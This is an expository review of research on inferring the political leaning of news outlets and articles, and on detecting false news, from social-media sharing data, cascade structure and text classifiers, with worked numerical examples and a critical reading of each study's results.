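Later work on classifying articles has often added a different kind of graph. *KGAP* (2021) uses a knowledge graph of 1,071 entities and 10,703 facts, which links politicians, parties and other political entities by facts rather than users by what they share. An algorithm can look up the people an article mentions in this graph, so it can classify an article that nobody has shared. According to Chun and colleagues, models that add various kinds of outside information have passed 90% accuracy, compared with nearly 85% for text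 alone. The objection about labels applies to these figures too.

Other researchers have used graphs to classify whole outlets. *GREENER* (2022) describes a graph that links websites with many visitors in common. The data came from Alexa, a web-traffic service that has since closed, which listed up to five similar sites for any website. The researchers started with outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, added the sites Alexa listed as similar, and repeated the step for the new sites. These links come from visits rather than shares, but they rely on the same assumption that outlets with similar audiences probably have similar politics.

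Manzoor, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *MGM*, used a version of this graph with 67,350 sites, only 859 of which had ratings. It is split into 44 separate pieces, and an ordinary graph network can't pass information from one piece to another. Their method therefore also searches the whole graph for a few rated outlets whose descriptions resemble that of the outlet in question. It then combines two predictions:

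p = η × p(from the outlet's own description) + (1 − η) × p(from the labels of similar outlets)

If the ordinary network gives an outlet a 50% chance of being on the left, all the similar outlets are on the left, and η is 0.8, the combined chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, or 60%.

The method helped weak networks more than strong ones. It raised a basic graph convolutional network's accuracy from 42.9% to 45.2%, but the best network's only from 55.1% to 55.5%. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 40.4% of the time.

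*A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) tested the same kind of audience graph together with four other sources: links between websites, lists of similar sites generated by a language model, the outlets' articles, and the outlets' Wikipedia pages. It used an older set of outlets with three categories and a new set of about 2,600 outlets with five.

| Accuracy for outlets | Most common label | Audience graph alone | Text alone | Everything combined |
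|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzoor and colleagues, three categories | 40.4% | 55.5% | 68.0% | 93.5% |
| *Multi-View Media Profiling Suite*, three categories | 36.7% | 61.7% | 81.6% | 97.6% |
| *Multi-View Media Profiling Suite*, five categories | 29.9% | 46.1% | 75.5% | 77.9% |

The audience graph alone is far less accurate here than Li and Goldwasser's sharing graph was for articles. One likely reason is that every test outlet is new to the algorithm, so it can't rely on recognising outlets. This fits the objection to the article results but doesn't prove it, because the data are so different. The audience graph has at most five similar sites per lookup, and two websites can have visitors in common because they cover the same city or sport.

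The combined result of 93.5% calls for some caution. Manzoor and colleagues could not collect text for every outlet, so they used the graph's predictions for those without it. With one language model, this raised accuracy from 62.8% to 88.4%. A graph that is right 55% of the time seems unlikely to produce such a large gain just by filling gaps. If a quarter of the outlets had no text, the graph's predictions would add at most 14 points, well short of the reported 26. If half had no text, total accuracy could not exceed 78%, even with perfect predictions for the other half. Either the graph was much more accurate for outlets without text, or the combination improved the results in some other way.

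The 97.6% comes from a test set of only 49 outlets, where a single outlet changes the accuracy by two points. The five-category test is more informative because it has 254 outlets. There, adding all the graphs to the text raised accuracy by 2.4 points, or about six outlets, and several simpler ways of combining them did worse than text alone. The audience graph was also barely more accurate than the graph built by asking GPT-3.5, already an old model, to name five websites similar to each outlet. That graph reached 44.3% without any audience data.

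## How much does social context add to reading the text?

An article's text is available as soon as it is published, but its social context builds up only as people share it and respond. Collecting that context is worthwhile only if it makes predictions more accurate than the text alone does. It adds a few percentage points of accuracy when predicting the political leaning of outlets. For single articles, how much it adds depends on whether the reference labels describe the article or its outlet.

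### Text and audience for outlets

Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2020), in *What Was Written vs. Who Read It*, compared text and social context using 864 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. They left out centre-left and centre-right outlets because they considered those categories ill-defined, and sorted the rest into left, centre and right. Leaving out those outlets makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

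For the text, they used BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns words into vectors, and averaged the vectors over each outlet's articles. They added measures of style, such as sentiment and complexity. For the audience, they averaged vectors of the Twitter biographies of 5,000 followers per outlet. They also collected views, likes and comments from YouTube, and Facebook's estimates for advertisers of how many liberals and conservatives are interested in each outlet. None of these audience data show who shared an article, but using them to infer an outlet's leaning relies on the same assumption that its audience resembles it politically.

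| Information about the outlet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common label | 40.4% |
| Facebook's audience estimates | 43.9% |
| YouTube views, likes and comments | 46.5% |
| Twitter followers' biographies | 65.4% |
| Best combination of audience data | 66.4% |
| Articles | 81.8% |
| Articles and audience | 84.9% |
| Articles, audience and Wikipedia page | 85.3% |

Baly and colleagues concluded that "what was written matters most". Adding the audience to the articles raised accuracy by three points, or about 26 outlets, which removed a sixth of the errors. The real gain may be slightly smaller, since they chose which features to combine after seeing how well each one worked on the same outlets. But it is close to the gain from adding graphs to text in the five-category test of the *Multi-View Media Profiling Suite*. A classifier with every available feature was only 80.3% accurate, less than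 one that used the articles alone.

Missing data lowered the accuracy of the audience features, because the researchers found Twitter profiles for only 72.5% of the outlets. If the classifier did no better on the remaining outlets than guessing the most common label, it must have been right for about 75% of the outlets with a profile, which is still less accurate than classifying by text.

The poor result for Facebook reflects these particular data more than Facebook audiences, since the scores that Bakshy and colleagues derived from Facebook shares closely match the slant of outlets' articles. Facebook may list someone as interested in an outlet even if they have never shared anything from it.

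How well text indicates political leaning also depends on the method used to analyze it. *Exploring the Ideological Nature of Journalists' Social Networks on Twitter* (2017) looked for phrases typical of each party in Congress. An existing measure of outlets' partisanship correlated more strongly with the Twitter networks of the outlets' journalists than with the outlets' use of those phrases.

### Articles from unfamiliar outlets

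In the outlet study, the classifier learned from about 690 outlets at a time. *We Can Detect Your Bias*, which classified single articles, used far fewer. In that study, BERT's accuracy fell by 43 points on outlets that were not in its training data. To find out why, Baly and colleagues trained BERT to identify an article's outlet instead of its leaning. BERT did this easily, picking the right one of 73 outlets for 80.1% of articles.

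They tried two ways to stop BERT from relying on this. In one, a second network tried to identify the outlet from BERT's vectors, and training penalised BERT when it succeeded. This raised accuracy on the unfamiliar outlets from 36.8% to 46.2%. The other used sets of three articles and minimised

L = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

- a is any article.
- p has the same leaning as a but comes from another outlet.
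- n comes from the same outlet as a but has a different leaning.
- D is the distance between two articles' vectors, and ε is a margin.

Suppose a is a left-leaning article in the Ledger, p is a left-leaning article from another paper and n is a right-leaning guest column in the Ledger. If BERT's vectors mainly reflect house style, a might be 1.2 from p and only 0.5 from n. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1.7. Training moves the vectors until p is closer to a than n is by at least the margin, when the loss is 0. This method reached 51.4%.

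The method might do better with other data. Each set needs two articles from the same outlet with different labels, so at least one of them must be among the 1,080 articles whose labels differ from their outlet's. The researchers drew 35,017 sets, so they must have used each of these articles more than 30 times on average.

| Information about the article | Accuracy on 12 unfamiliar outlets |
|---|---|
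| Most common label | 41.7% |
| Text | 36.8% |
| Text, after training on sets of three | 51.4% |
| Biographies of the outlet's Twitter followers | 62.7% |
| Biographies and text | 63.1% |
| Biographies and text, after training on sets of three | 72.0% |

For single articles, information about the audience predicts leaning better than the text does, the reverse of the result for outlets. One reason is that an article contains much less text than a whole website. Another is that about 97% of articles have the same label as their outlet, and followers' biographies give information about the outlet. Adding the text to the biographies improves the result by nine points, but this gain can't come mainly from spotting articles whose labels differ from their outlet's. If those are as rare in the test as in the whole collection, getting all of them right would add only about three points.

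### Language models and the meaning of "centre"

Large language models can judge an article's leaning without training on labelled outlets. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the headlines and texts of 12,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' collection, split equally among the three labels. Random guessing would get 33% right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 48.0%, followed by GPT-5 with 47.5%, and Ministral 3 was no better than guessing. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

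The models' most common error was choosing "centre" too often. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models cautious. The labels could also explain much of this error. Braghieri and colleagues found that at least half of the articles in the New York Times and Fox News were neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet. If this held for every left-wing and right-wing outlet in the test, a model that judged every article's text perfectly would match at most two thirds of the labels.

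Two other results fit this explanation. Most of the commercial models agreed with one another much more than with the labels, so they were probably responding to something real in the text, although they could also share a bias. The models had little trouble with obvious slant. When Kennedy and colleagues asked Grok 4 to write left-leaning summaries of articles, Gemini 3 Pro labelled 95% of them "left". When Grok 4 wrote faithful summaries instead, Gemini's labels matched those of the original articles only 44% of the time.

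"Centre" also means different things in different studies. Baly and colleagues use it for articles with a centrist ideology, not for articles without political bias. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of how well language models classify news, includes a prompt that defines centre publications as those that either show no significant bias or balance both sides. A model that follows this definition should classify a plain report from a left-wing paper as centre, but that would be an error under the usual labels.

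Better labels, assigned to individual articles, are scarce. According to *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025), only two of the datasets it surveyed have them, including Baly and colleagues' collection. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), which compares language models with AllSides labels for 9,830 articles, builds on the same collection.

None of these studies gave the models data on who shared the articles. No published study appears to have tested a current language model with and without such data on the same articles. The result would depend on how the articles were labeled. If people rated each text without knowing its source, data on sharers could help only by correcting the model's misreadings. If the labels describe outlets, the data could help a great deal, but so could the outlet's name.

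### Using shares to train a text model

Shares can also supply the labels for training a text model. The model learns to predict from an article's text which side is likely to share it, so it can score articles that nobody has shared. Li and Goldwasser similarly trained a text network on the predictions of their graph network.

Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) used this approach in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, a study of journalists who change outlets. They needed a slant score for each of more than nine million newspaper articles from 2013 to 2018, far more than people could rate. They obtained it in four steps:

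1. Collect the tweets of more than 1,800 accounts belonging to politicians, and download a sample of the articles they linked to.
2. Remove pages that aren't news, are very short or have no named author. This left 182,538 links, 70% of them from Democrats.
3. Label each article with the party of the politician who shared it.
4. Train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to predict that party from the text, giving both parties equal weight.

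The model had a balanced accuracy of 82% on articles it had not seen. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two parties, so always answering "Democrat" would score 50%, rather than the 70% it would score on ordinary accuracy.

In a separate test, Boxell and colleagues put all of each outlet's articles in either the training data or the test data. Balanced accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 83.1% when they split the articles without regard to outlet. This 6.2-point drop is far smaller than the 43-point drop in Baly and colleagues' test. The tests differ in many ways, including the number of categories, but the labels probably explain part of the contrast. Politicians from both parties can share articles from the same newspaper, so a model can't predict the party just by recognising the newspaper.

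The researchers also compared the scores with the judgements of crowd workers who had rated articles without seeing the outlet's name. For articles that the workers considered clearly partisan, the model's scores matched the workers' judgement of which side the article favoured more than 70% of the time, better than two older text methods.

With these scores, the researchers found that when journalists change newspapers, their articles move on average 77% of the way from the old paper's average slant to the new one's. In their main model, differences between journalists explain 10% of the variation in slant.

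Labels based on shares may reflect an article's subject rather than its wording, because the model estimates which party's politicians would share it. Boxell and colleagues find that several national newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, moved sharply to the left after the 2016 election. Some of this shift may come from a change in the news itself. An article about an investigation into a Republican president is useful to Democrats however neutral its wording, and such articles became more common once a Republican was president. Place names could also reveal the party, because politicians share local news. The researchers therefore trained two more versions of the model on articles from which a language model had removed geographical clues.

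### Social context in false-news detection

Researchers have developed social context furthest for detecting false news. Falsehood and political leaning are different things, and information that reveals one need not reveal the other. In Baly and colleagues' outlet study, followers' biographies were much less useful for predicting how factual an outlet's reporting was. They got 58.5% right, when the most common label alone would have got 52.4%. But false-news research has tested kinds of social context that studies of political leaning have mostly ignored. They fall into four groups:

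- Who shares: the sharers' profiles, past posts, friends and credibility.
- Shape: how deep and how wide the cascade is.
- Timing: how fast a story spreads and for how long.
- Replies: what people write in response.

The simplest way to use data about the sharers is to average their traits, as *The Role of User Profile for Fake News Detection* (2019) does with features from their profiles. The calculation is the same as for an audience score, with other traits in place of politics.

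Shu, Wang and Liu (2017) went further in *Beyond News Contents*. Their system, TriFN, gives every article and every user a list of ten numbers. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the words in the articles, the friendships between users and the political leaning of the publishers. It also pulls users towards the articles they shared by minimising

Σ W_ij g_ij ‖U_i − D_j‖²

where U_i and D_j are the numbers for user i and article j, and W_ij is 1 if the user shared the article and 0 otherwise. The strength of the pull, g_ij, depends on the user's credibility c_i, which runs from 0 to 1. It is c_i for a true article and 1 − c_i for a false one. A user with a credibility of 0.9 is therefore pulled nine times as strongly towards a true article as towards a false one, and a user with 0.2 is pulled four times as strongly towards the false one. TriFN estimates credibility from behaviour, on the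 theory that less credible users coordinate and form large clusters.

Shu and colleagues tested it on two small sets of stories that fact-checkers had judged, half of them true and half false.

| Accuracy | BuzzFeed (182 stories) | PolitiFact (240 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| Sharers alone | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Text and sharers, simple combination | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| TriFN | 86.4% | 87.8% |

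The sharers were more informative than the text. However, the text methods only counted types of words and rhetorical patterns, which is crude by current standards. Each test set had only 36 or 48 stories, although Shu and colleagues averaged their results over ten random splits. The BuzzFeed stories came from just nine publishers, so a system could do well by learning which publishers were unreliable.

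Another doubt about TriFN is that its published formula links users only to articles that already have a label, so the sharers of a new article don't directly affect its classification. They can help only through what the system has learned about words and publishers from other articles. The result for sharers alone is better evidence that knowing who shared a story helps, because it came from an older method that describes each story's own sharers.

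### Combining the sharers with the cascade

Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, combined information about who shares a story with the shape of its sharing cascade. Their system, UPFD, turns each sharer's 200 most recent tweets into a vector and does the same with the story's text. A graph neural network then combines these vectors along the links of the cascade, averages the result over all the users and adds the text vector again before classifying the story as true or false.

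They compared it with text-only methods and with GCNFN, an earlier system that uses sharers' profiles and comments along with the cascade.

| Accuracy | PolitiFact (314 stories) | Gossipcop (5,464 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Best text-only method | 76.5% | 85.8% |
| GCNFN (profiles, comments and cascade) | 83.2% | 96.4% |
| UPFD (past tweets and cascade) | 84.6% | 97.2% |

Social context added eight points for the PolitiFact stories and eleven for the Gossipcop stories, which are mostly about celebrities. Past tweets and comments were about equally useful.

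Dou and colleagues also removed all the links between users, which left the system with data on who had shared a story but not on how it had spread. In the version they used for this test, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6% on PolitiFact and from 95.5% to 93.9% on Gossipcop. Even without the links, the system did better than the best text-only method, so most of the benefit came from who shared the stories.

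These results probably overstate how well UPFD would detect a new story. The researchers collected each account's most recent tweets, and users may have written many of them long after sharing the story. For suspended or deleted accounts, the researchers substituted tweets from other people who had shared the same story. The data are also hard to rebuild because many of the original accounts are no longer accessible, so *Nothing Stands Alone* (2022) used the vectors that Dou and colleagues had published.

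Researchers have to guess part of a cascade's structure. Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so a chain of ten people looks like nine people who all retweeted the first. Dou and colleagues assumed that a user had seen the story from the most recent earlier sharer whom the user followed. If the user followed no earlier sharer, they chose the account with the most followers. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that such reconstructions can contain large errors, which grow with the size of the cascade. Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads typically hide the path in the same way.

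Timing data helps detection only if it is available early. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that cascades last 149.6 hours on average for false rumours and 71.6 hours for true ones, but a cascade's duration is known only once it ends. TriFN had an F1 score above 80% within 48 hours of a story's publication. That may still be too late for a viral story, because Baly and colleagues cite research in which some very viral claims got more than half of their shares in the first ten minutes.

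### Does shape matter apart from size?

The best-known evidence that false news spreads differently comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) in *The spread of true and false news online*. They collected about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, all about claims that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. They measured four properties of each cascade:

- Size is the number of users.
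- Depth is the largest number of retweet steps from the original tweet.
- Breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth.
- Structural virality is the average distance between two users in the tree. If a commentator posts the Ledger's article and nine followers retweet it directly, it is 1.8. If the same ten people pass the article along in a chain, it is 3.7.

False news scored higher on all four measures. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They never spread more than ten steps deep, whereas some false stories reached 19 steps. The differences were largest for political news.

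Vosoughi and colleagues found that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true stories, after allowing for differences between the accounts that spread them. The accounts that spread false news had fewer followers and were less active, so their reach can't explain the result. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

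However, size, depth and breadth are not independent. For example, a cascade of three people can't be more than two steps deep. Suppose each share of a true story leads to 0.5 further shares on average, and each share of a false one to 0.8. The average cascade then has two people for true stories and five for false ones. The expected number of people ten steps from the start is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, for a true story and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, for a false one. False stories are therefore far more likely to reach that depth, even though the only difference is how often people pass them along.

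Juul and Ugander tested this possibility in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). When they compared true and false cascades of the same size in Vosoughi and colleagues' data, the differences in structure almost entirely disappeared. False news had deeper and broader cascades because its cascades were larger. In data from another study, however, cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed in structure after the same matching. A cascade's shape can therefore add information beyond its size, but it adds little about whether news is true.

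Later work does not always make this distinction. *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs* (2026) cites Juul and Ugander as showing that cascades of similar size can differ substantially in structure. That holds for videos and petitions, but they found nearly the opposite for true and false news.

Pierri, Piccardi and Ceri (2019) obtained a more favourable result for network shape in *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks reliably reveals disinformation news*. For each of 12,753 articles with at least 50 tweets, they built a network of users who retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to one another. Their classifier used seven properties of each network, such as the size of its largest connected part and how often users formed tight groups, and no information about the text or who the users were.

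The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. This is the probability that it ranks a random article from a disinformation site above one from a mainstream site, and guessing would give 0.5. The labels apply to sites, not individual stories, so some articles on the disinformation sites may have been true. The researchers compared networks within broad size ranges, which removes only part of the effect of size, but size is unlikely to explain everything they found. In networks with more than 100 users, people who shared disinformation interacted with one another more, while mainstream news spread more by broadcast. These networks include replies and mentions, unlike Vosoughi and colleagues' retweet cascades, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

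### Shape and political leaning

No published study appears to have shown that the shape of a cascade alone reveals an article's political leaning. Pierri and colleagues did not try to predict leaning, but they had to account for it when they tested whether a classifier could tell disinformation networks from mainstream ones. Nearly three quarters of their disinformation networks came from right-wing sites, and about two thirds of the mainstream ones came from left-wing sites. A classifier that had only learned to separate right from left would therefore have seemed good at detecting disinformation. To check for this, they repeated the test using only left-wing sites and then only right-wing ones. The classifier still did better than guessing, so leaning can't account for the whole result.

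Other studies report average differences between left and right, but the differences vary with the platform and with what the researchers measured:

- *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (2012) found that right-leaning Twitter users formed a more tightly connected network and exchanged retweets with more people.
- *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* (2018) found very large broadcasters in the networks for centre and left-leaning news that were missing from the networks for other news.
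- *Conspiracy vs science* (2020) found almost no relation on Reddit between the size of a cascade and the political leaning of its source.
- *Whose Advantage?* (2022) compared tweets about YouTube videos on abortion. Of the tweets that nobody passed on, 41% of those about right-leaning videos came before the video had reached half its views, against 25% for left-leaning videos.
- *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) found that news from left-wing and right-wing outlets spread to different depths.

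An average difference between two large groups of articles may be far too small to classify a single article. A classifier could also use a cascade's shape to identify the outlet instead of the leaning, as it does with text. If a newspaper's own account has millions of followers, most people who retweet its articles will do so directly from that account, and the cascades will be wide and flat whatever the articles are about. A convincing test would have to compare cascades of equal size and use outlets not in the training data.

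## When does the signal mislead?

A researcher can calculate an audience score correctly and still misread it. People share some articles because they dislike them, and others because the subject interests them, regardless of its politics. In many countries, left and right aren't the only political sides. Most of the evidence also comes from Twitter, which has changed since researchers collected their data.

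### Sharing to criticise

Critical shares come mostly from the other side, so they usually pull an article's score towards zero. Suppose 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing users share a Ledger article, which gives it a score of −0.6. If 10 of the right-wing users are mocking it, the people who share it in agreement split 80 to 10, and counting only them would give a score of −0.78.

Wojcieszak and colleagues studied how politically engaged Twitter users shared posts by liberal and conservative politicians, pundits and news organisations between 2016 and 2019, using data on 20.7 million shares. Users added a comment to about a third of the posts they shared from the other side, but to fewer than a tenth of those from their own. Software trained on hand-coded examples classified 63% of the comments on the other side's posts as negative.

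The usual remedy is to leave out quote tweets, as Eady and Green and their colleagues did. In Wojcieszak and colleagues' data, liberals shared 10 posts from their own side for each opposing one, and conservatives shared 20. Without quote tweets, the figures rise to about 15 and 28. But leaving out quote tweets also discards the 37% of comments on opposing posts that weren't negative, and it misses people who mock an article in an ordinary post.

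The problem is probably smaller for news than the 63% suggests. About a fifth of all the quote tweets quoted tweets by Donald Trump. After adjusting for other factors, liberals' comments on posts from conservative news organisations were only 4% more likely to be negative than their comments on posts from liberal ones. For conservatives, the difference was 36%. The software also classified about half of the comments on posts from the commenter's own side as negative, so it may have counted some anger about the news as criticism of the post.

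A more precise remedy is to identify the critical tweets and remove only those. Shivaram, Bilgic and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Online Criticism of Partisan News Media Using Weakly Supervised Learning*, built a classifier for tweets that criticise an outlet itself rather than the people or events in its reports. They had few labelled tweets, so they wrote two rough rules to produce training labels:

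- A tweet is critical if it contains phrases such as "fake news", and not critical if it contains phrases such as "must watch".
- If more than 90% of the political accounts a user follows and more than 90% of the user's news tweets are on one side, any tweet naming an outlet on the other side is critical.

They combined the resulting labels and trained a language model to predict them from each tweet's text. On 312 tweets that people had labelled, the model had an AUROC of 0.84.

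The model classified about 9% of tweets about CNN and 7% of tweets about Fox News as critical. If 9% of CNN's sharers in DomainDemo had linked to it only to criticise it, and all of them were Republicans, removing them would move CNN's score from −0.13 to about −0.24 (assuming the two parties are equally large). The real effect could be smaller, because Shivaram and colleagues also counted replies and mentions that contain no link. It could also be larger, because in DomainDemo a single critical link counts as much as years of regular sharing.

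Removing critical tweets also made users' news look less varied. On a scale from 0 (everything from one political category) to 1 (an even spread over four), the average user's score fell from 0.358 to 0.339. Part of this drop may come from the method, because the second rule labels tweets about the other side's outlets as critical by definition, and the model learned from those labels.

The amount of criticism also changes over time. The critical share of tweets about liberal outlets tripled in mid-2017, and the share for conservative outlets doubled in late 2018. Someone comparing an outlet's scores from two periods could mistake a rise in criticism for a change in its audience.

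Critical sharing may also explain why studies disagree about which side shares more of the other's news. The same team's *Forecasting Political News Engagement on Social Media* (2024) started with more than 60 million tweets and analysed 5,838 politically engaged users over seven years, up to 2021. It sorted the users into 20 groups by behaviour and found that right-leaning groups engaged with left-leaning outlets more than left-leaning groups did with right-leaning ones. Wojcieszak and colleagues had found the reverse for shares.

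The two studies count different things. The forecasting study counts naming an outlet's account as engagement, even without a link, and its researchers say many users engage with opposing outlets to ridicule them. It also includes outlets that lean only slightly left or right. The slightly left outlets received 31% of all engagements and the slightly right ones 9%, so a conservative who posts ordinary reports from large newspapers can easily appear to be engaging with the other side. Wojcieszak and colleagues excluded moderate accounts from their comparison.

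### When reputation decides who shares

If people on the left refuse to share anything from the Courier because of its name, its score will stay far to the right whatever it publishes. The Associated Press story drew a different audience on each of four sites, which suggests that an outlet's reputation has some effect on who shares its stories. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey cited by Shivaram and colleagues, 61% of liberals distrusted Fox News and 58% of conservatives distrusted CNN. Only 9% of liberals distrusted the Daily Caller, which Shivaram and colleagues suggest may be more extreme than Fox News but is less popular. Reputation may therefore distort the scores of famous outlets more than those of obscure ones.

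The error is worst when researchers label users by the outlets they share, because the score then partly reproduces those labels. Labelling users from voter records avoids this circularity, but it doesn't correct for people's reluctance to share outlets they distrust.

One way to separate an article's appeal from its outlet's reputation is to compare the outlet's articles with one another. Suppose the left is a tenth as willing as the right to share anything from the Courier. An article that appeals equally to both sides then scores +0.82, because the right is ten times as likely to share it. An article that appeals three times as much to the left as to the right scores +0.54, because the right is still 3.3 times as likely to share it. Both scores are on the right, but dividing 10 by 3.3 recovers the factor of three. This works only if reputation reduces the left's sharing of every article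 by the same proportion. If the left never shares the Courier, every article scores +1 and the scores can't be used to tell the articles apart.

Real users do make exceptions, as the right-leaning audience for the New York Times editorial on the Scalise shooting showed. In *A political cartography of news sharing*, Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme found a broader pattern in Germany. Users to the right of centre shared most of the articles on national politics from the news magazine Focus. Its articles on climate and the environment circulated more among users to the left of centre, and right-wing users who distrust elites almost ignored them. If users had reacted only to the magazine's name, they would have shared both kinds of article alike.

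### A few people who share a great deal

An outlet can get many shares from only a few users. In *Characterizing the Social Media News Sphere through User Co-Sharing Practices*, Samory, Kesiz Abnousi and Mitra (2020) collected 31.6 million tweets with links to 639 news sources, posted between September 2016 and February 2017. More than two million users wrote them, but the most active 1% of users wrote 60% of the tweets.

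Sharing of fake news is even more concentrated. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied 664,391 registered American voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the group's fake news. Women, older adults and registered Republicans were overrepresented among these "supersharers", who seemed to retweet by hand rather than through automation.

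Suppose 100 people, half of them left-wing and half right-wing, share an article once each, and another five right-wing users post it 60 times each. Counting shares gives a score of +0.75, while counting people gives +0.05.

To limit the influence of heavy sharers, DomainDemo counts how many people share a site rather than how many times it is shared. Yang and colleagues also tried counting shares and got highly correlated results, so heavy sharers probably don't distort most sites' scores much. But with 129,127 sites, the correlation could be high even if hundreds of scores were badly wrong. False-news sites are the most likely to be affected, and a high Gini index, which means that a few people account for most of a site's shares, would flag them.

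Counting people rather than shares doesn't remove heavy sharers' influence on others. The supersharers reached 5.2% of registered voters on Twitter. If some of those voters retweeted what they saw, each would count as one more sharer.

The signal can also mislead when researchers find users by picking tweets at random and looking up who wrote them, because accounts that tweet more are more likely to be included. Yang, Hui and Menczer (2022), in *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations*, drew two samples of 8,092 accounts from 60 million tweets about the 2018 midterm elections. In the first, every account had an equal chance of selection. In the second, the chance rose with the number of tweets. More than 65% of accounts in the second sample had posted over 100 political tweets, compared with at most 12% in the first.

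For comparison, the researchers identified likely voters from photographs of people wearing "I Voted" stickers on election day. These voters tweeted about politics roughly as often as the accounts in the first sample. The hyperactive accounts in the second sample were more likely than these voters to share low-credibility information.

Heavy sharers may be more one-sided as well as more active. *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises* (2017) examined how Twitter users shared pro-Russian, independent Russian and pro-Ukrainian government sources during the crisis between Russia and Ukraine. On average, more than 85% of a user's shares went to sources from a single camp, compared with 90% for very active users. This increase is more believable than An and colleagues' similar finding, which was doubtful because their formula gave higher scores to heavier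 sharers. The percentage used here has the opposite bias, since a user with only one share automatically scores 100%.

DomainDemo's formula also doesn't correct for how many different sites each party shares. Democrats linked to an average of 74.9 sites each and Republicans to 54.5. That difference alone would give a typical site a score of about −0.16, slightly to the left of CNN's −0.13. But the extra sites Democrats shared could be mostly obscure, in which case the effect on CNN would be smaller.

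### Audiences that form around something other than party

People who share the same sites may have more in common than their politics, or something else entirely. Samory and colleagues grouped their 639 sources without using any information about politics. For each pair of sources, they compared the number of users who shared both with the number they would expect by chance:

similarity(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

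P(a) is the fraction of users who share source a. If 10% of users share one site and 10% share another, 1% should share both by chance. If 4% do, the similarity is log₂(4%/1%), or 2. Any negative result becomes zero. Correcting for chance keeps popular sites from looking similar just because many people share them.

A clustering algorithm then divided the sources into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Politics of the sources with a Media Bias/Fact Check rating |
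|---|---|---|
| Widespread news | New York Times, Wall Street Journal, Breitbart | All sides |
| Satire and clickbait | The Onion, Daily Kos | Left |
| Conspiracy and junk science | Corbett Report, Activist Post | Left and right |
| Fake news | abcnews.com.co | Right |

Ratings of political bias explained these groups poorly. The strongest pattern in the audiences, which accounted for 18% of the variation, separated conspiracy sites from sites closer to the political establishment. It was only weakly related to left and right.

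The choice of sources probably shaped this result, and a sample of ordinary newspapers might have produced a different map. Most of the sources studied came from OpenSources, a list that concentrates on misinformation, so a division between conspiracy theories and other news was likely to emerge. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only 101 of the 639 sources, and AllSides only 42. Politics mattered more than the poor fit suggests, because all the rated sources in two of the four groups were on the same side.

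The finding is a greater problem for methods that first look for groups and then label them left and right, such as Stefanov and colleagues' method. A score based on voter records still measures the party mix correctly. But if equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans share a conspiracy site, the site will score 0, and a news recommender that treats 0 as "centre" might offer it as a moderate alternative.

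Links can also appear together for reasons unrelated to taste. Nine hate sites ended up in the widespread group because users had tried to draw attention to them by putting their links in tweets with links to popular articles.

Living in the same place can also lead people to share the same news site. In DomainDemo, the Oklahoma City news site news9.com scores +0.30, and wickedlocal.com, a Massachusetts local news site, scores −0.39. Oklahoma votes heavily Republican and Massachusetts heavily Democratic, so these scores may reflect the states' politics as much as the sites' news.

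### More than two sides in Germany

A single left–right scale can make two outlets look alike when their audiences disagree about something else. Gaisbauer and colleagues tested this with about 500,000 tweets from March 2023 that linked to 26 German news outlets. They used correspondence analysis to estimate users' political positions from which of 433 members of parliament they followed, and could do this for the users behind 60% of the shares.

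Correspondence analysis is supposed to correct for how famous each politician is, but here the second-strongest pattern still mostly reflected politicians' follower counts (a rank correlation of 0.79). Gaisbauer and colleagues dropped that pattern, built a map from the first and third, and rotated it until its axes best matched the positions political scientists had assigned to the parties. One axis runs from left to right, and the other combines distrust of elites, opposition to European integration and support for trade barriers. The AfD, a right-wing populist party, is far from all the other parties on the map.

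On the left–right axis alone, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) and Die Welt have similar audiences, while people left of centre share the Süddeutsche Zeitung. On both axes together, the Süddeutsche and the FAZ have similar audiences, and Die Welt is the only one of the three with many sharers near the AfD.

The exact meaning of the second axis is less certain than its correlations with party positions, all above 0.9, might suggest. Gaisbauer and colleagues had only seven parties to compare, counting the two Christian Democratic parties separately, and tried 32 issues at every angle of rotation. With so few parties, some issues would probably fit well by chance, especially any on which the AfD stands apart. Die Welt's audience still differs from the other two audiences, whatever the axis is called.

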